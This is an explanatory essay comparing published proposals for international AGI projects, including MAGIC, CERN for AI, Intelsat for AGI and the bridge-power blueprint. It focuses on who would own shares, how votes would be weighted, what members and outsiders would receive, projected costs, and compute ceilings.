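# Who would own and control an international AGI project: shares, votes and benefits in the published proposals

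## What owning, voting in and using a joint AI project mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. A few companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that governments take part jointly, usually through a project that several states sponsor and oversee. Their favourite precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The published designs differ widely on who would own what the project builds, who would control it and who could use it.

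### The proposals

The oldest and most drastic of the designs is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed developing advanced AI in one secure facility, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else in the world. *CERN for AI*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations in 2024, proposed a milder plan for a public laboratory that would let Europe build its own frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time. The think tank worked out the laboratory's structure in *Building CERN for AI* in 2025.

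Four more designs or studies followed between March 2025 and January 2026. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reviewed the history of the satellite organisation Intelsat, including how it weighted votes and paid returns. In July, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposed that companies keep building AGI while people and governments worldwide buy their shares, a model he describes as "basically the status quo". In November, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addressed what it calls bridge powers, countries that have serious AI talent, data and computers but lack the scale to keep up with the frontier alone.

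The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", which MacAskill set out in January in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It contains a draft treaty for a project under American leadership, with a percentage for each group of shareholders. MacAskill says the specifics are almost certainly off, and he wrote them down so that others could criticise them. He and his colleagues say in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that they do not currently plan to continue most of this research.

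### What the authors mean by AGI

The proposals do not share a definition of AGI, and some aim at something else. The Centre for Future Generations wants "trustworthy general-purpose AI", meaning systems that handle many kinds of task. Abecassis and colleagues write about frontier AI, a category that changes as the best models improve. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that AGI has no unified definition and quote the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bostrom means AGI capable enough that its full deployment could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security.

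Even Forethought's two Intelsat papers define AGI differently. Under MacAskill and Hadshar's 2025 definition, one model, or several together, must match the best humans at practically every cognitive task that matters to the economy. The 2026 draft treaty drops the word "cognitive" and requires AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that matched the best chemists but cost more to run than their salaries could count as AGI under the 2025 definition but would not under the 2026 one.

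The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that the parties must replace within five years of AGI arriving, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A member with a favourable interim ownership share would therefore have a reason to argue that AGI had not arrived yet. MacAskill foresees an expert committee deciding whether it has, if necessary.

The limits states accept, by contrast, do not depend on how AGI is defined. Both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI base them on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for everyone outside the facility. The Intelsat for AGI treaty requires permission and oversight above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times more. A government could come under either rule long before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

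### Why states would pool their efforts, and what they would want for it

One reason is the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses it or thirty. The cost of running the finished model grows with use, so each country's bill depends on how much it uses. Abecassis and colleagues build their case on this difference. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they warn that the underlying method has significant limitations. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. On their account, a middle-sized country that acts alone has two bad options. It can buy foreign systems and accept that the supplier may read its data,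 change the terms or cut off the service (which they call dependency), or it can hold back and fall behind economically and militarily (weakness).

Safety is the other main reason. Hausenloy and colleagues think that competition favours unsafe systems, because safer designs are slower to build and less capable at first, and that only a single developer avoids this pressure. Forethought argues that a project with no close rival could pause during a period of very rapid progress, and that even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable.

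Another concern is who would control the result. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider the possibility that the first AGI project gains so large an advantage that it becomes a de facto world government. They offer a deliberately crude model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to act together to do so, the chance falls to 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 0.16 per cent for four countries. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but democracies sometimes shift in the same direction at the same time. The true figure for four countries is therefore probably higher, though it is still hard to see how a single government would be safer in this respect.

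Even with these reasons, a state will still care about the terms. A government that stops its own frontier training will want something firm in exchange, because it will have no programme of its own to return to if the project later withholds a model, raises the price or deploys something the government objects to. Hausenloy and colleagues treat benefit sharing as a core incentive to sign, and note that scientific results can be shared with one more recipient at almost no extra cost. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a government outside the project may steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres if it expects others to dominate it. They conclude that outsiders need major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

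The bridge-power partnership differs because Abecassis and colleagues don't ask for a moratorium. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and their claim on the results would be closer to an investor's or a subscriber's.

### Equity, votes and access

"A share in the project" can mean at least three things, and discussions of joint AI projects often confuse them. Equity is an ownership share that entitles the holder to part of the profits and assets. A vote is a say in decisions, and access is a right to use the models. A state can hold any one of these without the others.

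Intelsat for AGI lets companies and individuals buy equity and collect profits, but only countries vote. Non-members that keep to the limits on training, which the plan calls "countries in good standing", receive a fraction of the profits and can pay for access to some models, but have no say in the project's decisions. Bostrom describes a company with several classes of share, all of which pay profits, and uses 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share as illustrative numbers. If all shares pay the same dividend, someone with 1,000 shares of the lowest class has as many votes as the holder of a single top-class share but earns a thousand times as much. In the original Intelsat, as MacAskill and Hadshar recount, members invested capital, paid charges for the service and received returns. Votes were based on use, so the heaviest user of international telephony had the most.

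A promise of "access" to a model is vague unless it specifies the kind of access and who could withdraw it. The weakest kind is an API, a connection through which customers send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The operator can slow it, restrict it or switch it off. The strongest is possession of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces; whoever has them and enough computers can run the model without anyone's permission. A licence can give any level of access in between, depending on its terms. Abecassis and colleagues leave this choice to the founding members, who might license the models, run them centrally for all members, release them openly or combine these approaches.

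One of the three rights can also gain value while another loses it. If a project gave away its medical discoveries, access would be worth a great deal and equity very little, because there would be no profit to divide. If it sold its services at monopoly prices, shareholders would profit, while users with no equity would pay the higher prices without sharing in the gains. Votes affect decisions whose consequences money cannot easily remedy, such as which values the system follows, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. A small country might reasonably value guaranteed access more than a larger dividend, or a veto over military deployment more than both.

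### Why a vote share is not the same as power

Suppose that a project has three members. A holds 52 per cent of the votes, B holds 33 and C holds 15. Whether a coalition can pass a decision depends on the rule:

| In favour | Combined votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 52 | passes | fails |
| B alone | 33 | fails | fails |
| C alone | 15 | fails | fails |
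| B and C | 48 | fails | fails |
| A and C | 67 | passes | passes |
| A and B | 85 | passes | passes |
| A, B and C | 100 | passes | passes |

Under a simple majority rule, A decides everything, and on paper B and C have no influence, although they hold 48 per cent of the votes between them. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs the support of either B or C. B has more than twice as many votes as C, but the two are equally powerful because either can give A the votes it needs and neither can pass anything without A. A is still in a strong position because it can deal with whichever partner asks for less. B and C can block A if they vote together, but they cannot make A do anything.

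The result is also sensitive to small changes. A and C together exceed the 66.7 per cent threshold by a third of a point. If one point moves from C to B, A and C have 66 per cent and fall short. C's votes then never affect an outcome, and B has a veto.

So a member's percentage of the votes means little unless we also know the threshold and the decisions it applies to. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI relies on this to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The crude model of autocracy depends on the same details, because its exponent is the number of governments that would have to act together, not the number of members. In the example, A can decide alone under a simple majority, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. The two-thirds rule requires two governments to act together, which lowers the risk to 4 per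 cent. Adding two members with a few votes each would not lower the risk if A could still decide alone.

There is also a dispute about how to weight each country's vote. One vote per country is simple, but MacAskill and Hadshar object that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. If votes were weighted by population and AGI made rapid population growth possible, perhaps through digital citizens, the country that grew fastest could take over the project. They therefore prefer fixed weights that differ between countries, but admit that these could become very disproportionate as populations change. This is one of their reasons for wanting any first arrangement to be temporary.

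### Four questions for each proposal

The distinctions above come down to four questions that one can put to any of these designs:

- Who owns the project?
- Who votes, and with what weight?
- What do members receive?
- What do outsiders receive?

The proposals vary a good deal in how precisely they define owning, voting and using. Intelsat for AGI gives numbers for ownership and votes. Hausenloy and colleagues promise an equitable distribution of benefits among signatories but specify neither shares nor a voting rule, and MacAskill and Hadshar, in the Intelsat study, left voting shares and benefit-sharing to future work. In Bostrom's model the word "member" hardly applies, because anyone who buys a share is an owner and a government has only the votes attached to the shares it buys. For most countries, the question of use may matter most, since Intelsat for AGI, for instance, names nine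 founding members.

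## CERN for AI and the bridge-power partnership: members pay, govern and get access

CERN has no shareholders. Its member states pay for the laboratory every year and vote in its Council, but this doesn't entitle them to a profit. The Centre for Future Generations and the bridge-power blueprint both use CERN as a model for a joint AI project, but they depart from it because an advanced AI model can earn money and do damage in ways that a physics result cannot.

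### How CERN itself works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended in 1971), each member state has one vote in the Council, whatever its size. Ordinary matters need a simple majority of the states present and voting. New programmes, the choice of a Director-General and the scale of contributions need two thirds of all members, and admitting a new state needs unanimity. A state generally can't vote on a programme it has not joined. A state loses its vote on all matters if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless two thirds of the members excuse it.

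Payments, unlike votes, depend on the size of a country's economy. Every three years the Council sets a scale based on average net national income, and it can ask less of poorer members. The largest contributors can therefore be outvoted on how much they pay. Suppose a laboratory with these rules had 20 members and the six richest paid 75 per cent of the budget. The other 14 would be just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to set the scale, although they paid only a quarter of the budget. The Council can limit this risk by capping any one state's share of a programme's cost. Any participating state can then block a change to the cap by voting against it.

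The convention treats members somewhat like owners only when a programme ends or CERN dissolves. The participating states then divide any surplus in proportion to what they have paid. Until then there is nothing to distribute. A state that joins late makes a special payment towards equipment the others have already bought, and CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions. The new member pays to join, as an investor would, but gets no share it could sell.

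Members also get no privileged access to the results. CERN is barred from working on military requirements and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A physicist in a country that pays nothing can read the same papers as one in a country that pays a fifth of the budget. Governments accept this openness because nobody can charge for a measurement of a particle's mass or use it to attack a power grid, but they would be much less willing to accept it for a frontier model.

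### A board of governments with unequal votes

The Centre for Future Generations proposes that governments control CERN for AI, but without the equal votes that members have at CERN. The founding members would be the EU states, the other members of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and trusted countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send one political representative to a Member Representative Board. Votes there could be "partly weighted" by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

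The Centre gives no formula for the weights, and "partly" covers a wide range. If every country in those groups joined, along with the three named partners, the board would have 33 members. Suppose that the four largest investors supplied 20, 15, 12 and 10 per cent of the members' money, and that major decisions needed two thirds of the votes:

| How votes are divided | Votes of a state that supplies 20% of the money | Votes of a state that supplies 0.1% | Largest investors needed to block a major decision |
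|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, as at CERN | 3.0% | 3.0% | 12 |
| Half equally, half by investment | 11.5% | 1.6% | 4 |
| Entirely by investment | 20.0% | 0.1% | 2 |

These contributions are invented, but the differences between the rows would be large under any realistic set of figures. The four largest investors could supply 57 per cent of the money and still lose every major decision if votes were equal, whereas two of them could block any decision if votes depended entirely on investment. The Centre for Future Generations leaves the founders to negotiate the exact threshold for strategic decisions. A government would need to know both the threshold and the voting formula to work out how much influence its money would buy.

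Some decisions, including changes to how the institution operates and expands, could require both a supermajority of all members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The second requirement would have no effect at first, because all members would be founders. As new states joined, the founders could become a minority on the board and still block a change to the original mission.

Under the Centre's plan, the EU could pay a large part of the bill and have almost no formal say. The Centre expects the EU budget to supply part of the core funding, but it ties voting weight to each country's investment. The European Commission might get an additional seat, but only to break ties, which would be rare with 33 members and unequal votes. The seat would make no difference on major decisions, because these need a supermajority and an evenly split vote would fail.

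Companies would have no votes. The Centre for Future Generations wants them in an advisory role so that the public can hold someone accountable for the institution's decisions. For similar reasons, it chose politicians over scientists for the board. It argues that AI is becoming a geopolitical matter and that a board that looked neutral would only hide political influence.

### What the board and its experts would decide

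The board would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them. It would also set the terms of membership, oversee expansion and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. The director would make everyday decisions and could hire and dismiss the rest of the leadership. The Centre for Future Generations cites the European Space Agency as a model for this division of powers, because the agency's Council sets strategy and its Director General runs the agency.

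Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. Its members would propose their successors, subject to the politicians' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge a programme or make a model more widely available. It would also help write the institution's safety and security rules and check that staff followed them. Neither board could overrule the member states. Their influence would come from the information they provided and from the embarrassment a government would face if it ignored a published warning.

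The Centre for Future Generations also wants a plan for changing the governance as AI improves. The Mission Alignment Board would define triggers in advance, such as a model with extreme potential for military use, and the checks each would bring into force. Planning ahead is sensible because governments under pressure tend to improvise. But the Centre is unclear about who must approve the plan. In one passage both the member states and the Executive Director must agree, while in another the member states make the final decision. Under the first version, a director could block a plan that limited the director's own power.

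Members could also discipline one another, which the Centre thinks is too difficult in existing international bodies. The penalties it mentions are suspending a member's vote, restricting its access to sensitive technology, and expelling it for serious breaches such as passing that technology on without permission.

### What members and outsiders would receive

Full members would vote and could use the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would pay, but full members would pay substantially more. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that both might also have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

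What anyone could do with a particular model would depend on how dangerous it was. The Centre for Future Generations describes three stages:

- The institution would start by releasing its models openly, so that small companies could build on them.
- Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in exchange for funding for its programmes.
- Models that raised extreme security concerns would stay on the institution's own computers, and customers would pay to use them from outside.

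Countries that never join would do well at first, because they could use the open models for free. Their universities and businesses could also take part in some programmes under strict security rules. As the models became more powerful, however, free access would end, and outsiders would depend on what the institution and its licensees chose to sell. Membership would therefore be worth least in the early years, when the institution most needed money, and most in later years, when existing members might be reluctant to admit anyone else.

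A government could also benefit by hosting part of the project. Only the sensitive research would need a central site. The rest could go to partner institutions across Europe, just as ARPA, the American defence research agency, relied on outside laboratories for much of its work. A small member might get a research programme or a computing centre even if it rarely affected the outcome of a vote.

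### Money, revenue and the legal form

The Centre for Future Generations puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. If the member states paid all of it, a 1 per cent share would be €300–350 million, compared with the €99.3 million Canada contributed to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The EU and private partners would pay some of the cost, however. The Centre warns that the sum would not sustain the institution for long, because AI chips last about four years on average.

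As a way to secure longer-term funding, it cites CERN, where it says members commit for at least seven years. The CERN convention is weaker, because it required only that the convention itself be in force for seven years before any member could give notice, and it came into force in 1954. Since 1961, a member has been able to leave at the end of the year after it gives notice, unless the Council has set a minimum period for a programme that the state has joined. A government that wanted firm commitments from its partners would need a stricter clause than CERN's.

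The institution would also earn money. It could license models, rent out spare computing capacity and accept company funding for particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property. Revenue at the third stage of access might exceed what the programmes cost, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks this could lead to new ways of sharing benefits among members, though it does not say what they would be. Members would be close to shareholders if the surplus were divided according to how much each had invested, but the arrangement would stay closer to CERN's if the surplus reduced everyone's contributions or paid for more research.

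The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with public and private partners. Many such bodies reinvest their profits, but the law allows them to distribute profits to members if the governing board agrees. The Good Lobby, which the Centre commissioned to compare six existing models, found this form the best fit. A new treaty organisation like CERN would probably take years to establish, whereas the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which provides Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

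In EuroHPC, unlike CERN, the EU holds half the votes and the participating states share the other half. The Centre for Future Generations notes that on some decisions a state's weight depends on its investment. If 33 states took part, an equal split of their half would give each about 1.5 per cent of all votes. If they split it by investment, a state that had supplied a fifth of the states' money would have 10 per cent. In both cases, a two-thirds majority would require the EU and states holding at least a third of the states' votes.

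The Centre does not adopt this rule. It recommends EuroHPC's legal form and cites EuroHPC as a precedent for weighted voting, but it would reduce the EU from half the votes to a possible tie-breaker. The EU would be difficult to persuade if its budget were paying much of the cost.

Members from outside the EU would have a different worry. EuroHPC rests on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which repealed a 2018 regulation. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could have full votes on the board of CERN for AI, but the Council, which consists of ministers from EU states, could still rewrite the board's rules without them. CERN's members have better protection because an amendment to its convention takes effect only when all of them have accepted it in writing. The Centre wants non-EU countries to be equal partners, but a Joint Undertaking does not automatically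 make them so. A separate agreement with them might partly achieve this.

### The bridge-power blueprint: access without a voting rule

CERN for AI would be a European institution with a few outside partners, while Abecassis and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write for bridge powers on any continent. Their blueprint says much less about control than CERN for AI does, and it specifies no vote weights, supermajority or ownership shares. They ask for rapid decisions, oversight by member states and a leadership with room to act, and they warn against the long search for consensus that slowed some earlier projects. That description could fit a partnership with equal votes or one in which three large contributors decided everything.

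Under the bridge-power proposal, firms in member countries would have "guaranteed, cheap access" to the jointly developed models and could concentrate on adapting them and building applications. Governments would depend less on foreign suppliers. Unlike CERN, the partnership would also be useful to its members' armed forces.

How much access each member would get is less settled. Abecassis and colleagues say licences might give all members the same rights, or might give each member rights that depend on how much it had contributed in money, computers, data or staff. They cite CERN's proportional contributions as a precedent for the second arrangement, but CERN's members pay in proportion to their income and everyone gets the results. Letting a country that contributes more also use more is closer to a commercial consortium.

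Equal and scaled licences would lead to quite different partnerships. Suppose one member supplies 30 per cent of the resources and another 2 per cent. With equal licences, both can run the same model as widely as they like, so the smaller contributor gets an excellent bargain. With scaled licences, the smaller contributor might get a fifteenth as much computing time, or a licence for fewer purposes, and guaranteed access would be worth less to it. The partnership would also have to value contributions in kind. Ten thousand chips have a market price, but a national archive of medical records or the secondment of forty good researchers does not, so whoever set the exchange rate would in effect be dividing up the benefits.

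The founders would also decide the form of release, as well as the voting rule. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for the sake of illustration. They offer a reason to expect that members would share the technology more generously than a single country would. A government that controls a model alone faces few internal obstacles to withholding it, whereas partners with different interests would find it harder to agree on a blanket refusal. This is plausible if withholding the model requires broad consent, but if releasing it does, the same disagreements would prevent its release. The blueprint does not specify whether the model would be shared or withheld by default.

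### What members would be paying for

The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. For the training run, Abecassis and colleagues start from the roughly $480 million cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiply by 2.4 each year, the growth rate for the most expensive models between 2016 and 2024. For the cluster, they start from $3 billion of hardware and multiply by 1.9 each year. The training figure leaves out salaries. Each figure covers one run or one cluster, although a leading company may pay for several in a year.

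Most of the other forecasts cited in the blueprint are higher than its own. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while the blueprint's method gives about $1.15 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. The blueprint's projections are best read as a rough minimum cost of entry. Even on its figures, one leading cluster in 2028 would use up most of the €25 billion that the Centre for Future Generations sets aside for data centres, and another year of growth at the same rate would raise the cluster's price to about $39 billion.

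Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term, but think they don't need to. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip), roughly 7 per cent of the American total. The partnership would instead bet on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals and manufacturers need and which Abecassis and colleagues think the market undersupplies. It would also try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That count includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in California, so the partnership could probably hire far fewer.

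The partnership would depend on American chips, and the blueprint assumes that members could go on buying them. If Washington tightened its export rules, the project could stall no matter how the members had divided shares and votes.

### Owning a company instead

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at the same middle-sized countries but proposes that they build a business. Airbus began as a government-backed consortium of European aircraft makers formed to compete with Boeing. In the AI version, each country would name a national entity, which could be a private company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. These entities would join in a Public AI Company, which would train large base models and sell them through a single service. Each entity would adapt the models to its own language and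 run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft bought from Airbus.

States could take equity in this company, unlike CERN's members under its convention. But Tan and colleagues give no percentages and leave the structure open. The company could be a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation whose members keep much of their independence, or a new structure designed for the purpose. In a merger, the national entities would presumably exchange their businesses for shares. If France's entity were Mistral, the shares would belong to Mistral's investors, and the French government would have a shareholder's vote only if it had bought shares. In a federation, each entity would keep its own assets, so there might be little joint property.

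The case for some public ownership is that a state that has only subsidized a firm has no shares to vote against its sale. Tan and colleagues mention Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used public supercomputers before the American chip maker AMD bought it. They suggest another way to keep the benefits public, in which a country could choose to run its national entity as a regulated utility. The utility would earn a capped return on its computers and have to offer everyone affordable access. Citizens would then benefit through low prices, and dividends would matter less.

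The company could start very small. Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people from two laboratories could produce a first version in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. They oppose permanent national quotas for contributions, because these would let each government insist on a share of the work, and they want a planned shutdown if the company fails to grow. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how AI laboratories and cloud providers have already pooled computing resources, without needing a treaty, for Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland. Apertus is still far from a shared frontier programme.

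### The objections to CERN for AI

Tan and colleagues criticize the CERN model. They expect a research consortium to have the wrong incentives for making products and limited access to capital. As evidence, they cite a series of publicly funded language models that they say hardly anyone uses. They argue that twenty laboratories, each with its own research agenda, will compete for a fixed pot of money without having to please a customer.

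The Centre for Future Generations anticipates part of this criticism. Programme Directors would run ambitious projects with little interference, while a separate group of engineers would look for practical uses and for companies that wanted them. The institution would then license its models for commercial use. This answers the charge of academic drift fairly well, but the institution would still be one step away from its users, because other firms would normally sell what it made. It isn't obvious that a company would do better. According to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's assistant had less than 4 per cent in France. Mistral is a private firm with a strong incentive to please customers, so the weakness of European models must have other causes as well, such as scale and a late start.

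A blunter objection is that Europe cannot afford to take part. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a budget of €10–12 billion a year, while American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. In January of that year, the Centre replied that the largest American project had not yet secured its funding and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources, had just shown how far new training methods could go. It also did not promise a frontier model from the first day. The institution would have to improve Europe's competitiveness and security straight away and be capable of reaching the frontier later. DeepSeek's success shows that a laboratory with a smaller budget can get close to the leaders, but staying close is harder because the leaders can adopt the same methods and run them on far more chips.

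If that is so, governments might do better to use open models that others have paid for. Abecassis and colleagues take this seriously, since they say some open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain capabilities. They answer that licences can forbid military use, and that the governments of leading states will probably stop open releases once models become dangerous enough. A country that had not funded its own programme by then would have no alternative. This argument depends on a prediction about American and Chinese policy, but a government that relied on open models would also be making a prediction, and would have fewer options if it were wrong.

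The political objection bears most directly on votes. The Centre for Future Generations fears that governments with influence over funding would steer it to their own industries, so it would keep them out of everyday decisions. But weighted votes give the largest contributors influence, and the Centre itself presents research sites spread across Europe as a benefit of joining. A finance minister who has paid in a billion euros will ask how much of it is being spent at home, and a director who needs that minister's vote for reappointment or for the next large training run will find it hard to ignore the question.

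The public sector's record on hiring is also a problem. The European Court of Auditors reported that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed on its small administration and the scarcity of specialists. The Centre for Future Generations replies that EuroHPC adopted restrictive employment rules voluntarily and that a new Joint Undertaking would not have to do the same. The law may allow competitive salaries, but member states would still have to publicly approve paying staff several times what a minister earns.

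### What the European Commission has set up instead

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI in her political guidelines for 2024–2029. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. This virtual institute brings together computing power, data, funding and expertise for scientists who develop AI or use it in their research. It is not a laboratory where governments pool billions to train a frontier model and vote on its release.

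The larger sums are going into computers. EuroHPC already supports AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, but the Centre for Future Generations considers them too small for frontier work. Each can receive up to €400 million in computing investment, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips at the time. In 2025 the Commission proposed adding AI Gigafactories, which EU Monitor's *Amending Council Regulation 2021/1173* (2025) defines as facilities able to handle every stage of a very large model's life, from development and training to large-scale use. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. The current consolidated text of the Council of the European Union's regulation on EuroHPC is dated 20 January 2026.

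Gigafactories would supply much of the hardware that either proposal needs, but they would not by themselves create a joint model. A state that helps pay for a gigafactory may get a share of its computing time but no say over what anyone trains there.

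## MAGIC: one lawful developer, equal benefits and no voting rule

MAGIC would replace private companies at the frontier, whereas CERN for AI and the bridge-power partnership would compete with them. The plan from Hausenloy and colleagues would make it illegal for anyone else to train a model above a set size.

### Why they want a single developer

Hausenloy and colleagues think somebody has to watch each large training run as it happens and be ready to abort it, because a system could improve rapidly while still in training. Some proposals for overseeing AI relied on testing a model once a company had finished it, which they think is too late. They argue that supervising runs in progress requires one tightly controlled facility and a ban on large runs anywhere else.

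The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single centre could slow safety research, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would be somewhat less secure.

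MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. Once it had done that, it would slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Outside the facility, governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the ceiling. Later they would track AI chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. Systems for narrow tasks, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would stay legal.

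Someone who shares these fears could still object to exempting MAGIC. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory doesn't know either, and guarding the site would not make the system any easier to control. The best reply is that a laboratory without rivals can stop without being overtaken. But this only helps if the people in charge do stop, and governments that have waited years for the promised benefits may be impatient.

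### Broad membership, narrow access

Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible commitment that every country can sign the agreement, partly because the moratorium works better the more countries observe it. But a facility open to researchers from every signatory would be hard to keep secure, so they propose broad participation in the moratorium while limiting who takes part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose its scientists for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and aim for international representation where possible.

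A typical signatory would therefore give up large-scale training and might have no citizen inside the facility. Nor would it automatically see the research. MAGIC would vet findings before sharing them, even with signatories, because a method that makes small models more capable might make the largest ones far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues expect such countries to join anyway, for the economic benefits and greater safety. They also say that states outside the race could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development". It is hard to see how a country could do that without a researcher in the facility or a known number of votes.

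The first benefits would be scientific. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and might find new medical treatments. These benefits depend least on the monopoly, because a national laboratory could lawfully pursue the same discoveries as long as its training runs stayed under the ceiling.

The larger gains would come later, if MAGIC judged general-purpose systems safe enough to use and those systems took over a large share of paid work. Member states might deploy the systems themselves, and Hausenloy and colleagues say the profits would then need to be shared equitably. The states that deployed the systems most widely would presumably earn most of the money, so they would have to hand some of it over. The plan calls for a mechanism to share benefits but does not describe one.

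Governments could also use the word "equitable" to defend very different ways of dividing the benefits. Suppose that 100 signatories with five billion people between them had $1 trillion a year to share. If every country got an equal sum, each would receive $10 billion, which is $10,000 a head in a state of one million people and $10 a head in a state of one billion. If the money were divided equally among people, everyone would get $200, so the small state would receive $200 million and the large one $200 billion.

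### What the plan leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues propose no shares or voting rule. They say that member states would support MAGIC collectively, but not who would own it or the models and patents it produced. If the plan worked, outsiders would gain from a safer world, but it offers them no other benefits and would restrict their access to chips.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and what laws would enforce it. They aim to offer "one positive vision of the future" on which later regulation could build, and they present MAGIC as one possible scenario rather than the only solution. That is a reasonable aim for a short paper, but a voting rule is part of the vision itself. Without one, a reader can't tell whether MAGIC would be an assembly of the world's governments or a body run by the United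 States and China, which the paper names as possible champions of the project.

The paper's precedents don't show how countries would run MAGIC together. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and switched to substitutes, but they did not have to jointly run the world's only factory or decide how to divide its profits.

### A ceiling far below today's frontier

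The suggested ceiling of 10^24 FLOP was already strict in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up by one of MAGIC's three proposers, described it as around the size of ChatGPT.

Training runs have since far exceeded the ceiling of 10^24 operations, by a rough calculation. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations. The $480 million that the bridge-power blueprint gives as Grok 4's training cost then buys about 3.5 × 10^26, or 350 times the ceiling. If the chips cost twice as much, the run would still be about 175 times the ceiling. A government that adopted this ceiling today would probably forbid companies to train a replacement for any leading model they now sell.

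Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the computing ceiling over time, because better algorithms get the same ability from less computing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from cheaper chips, which don't affect a limit measured in operations. Each cut to the ceiling would make more research illegal outside MAGIC.

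### Why a monopoly makes the voting rule matter more

In *Taking control*, MAGIC would set and revise the ceiling. To train a model between that ceiling and a second, lower threshold, a company would have to convince a national regulator, certified by MAGIC, that the model was safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. The same organisation would therefore build the most advanced AI, decide what everyone else could build and certify their regulators.

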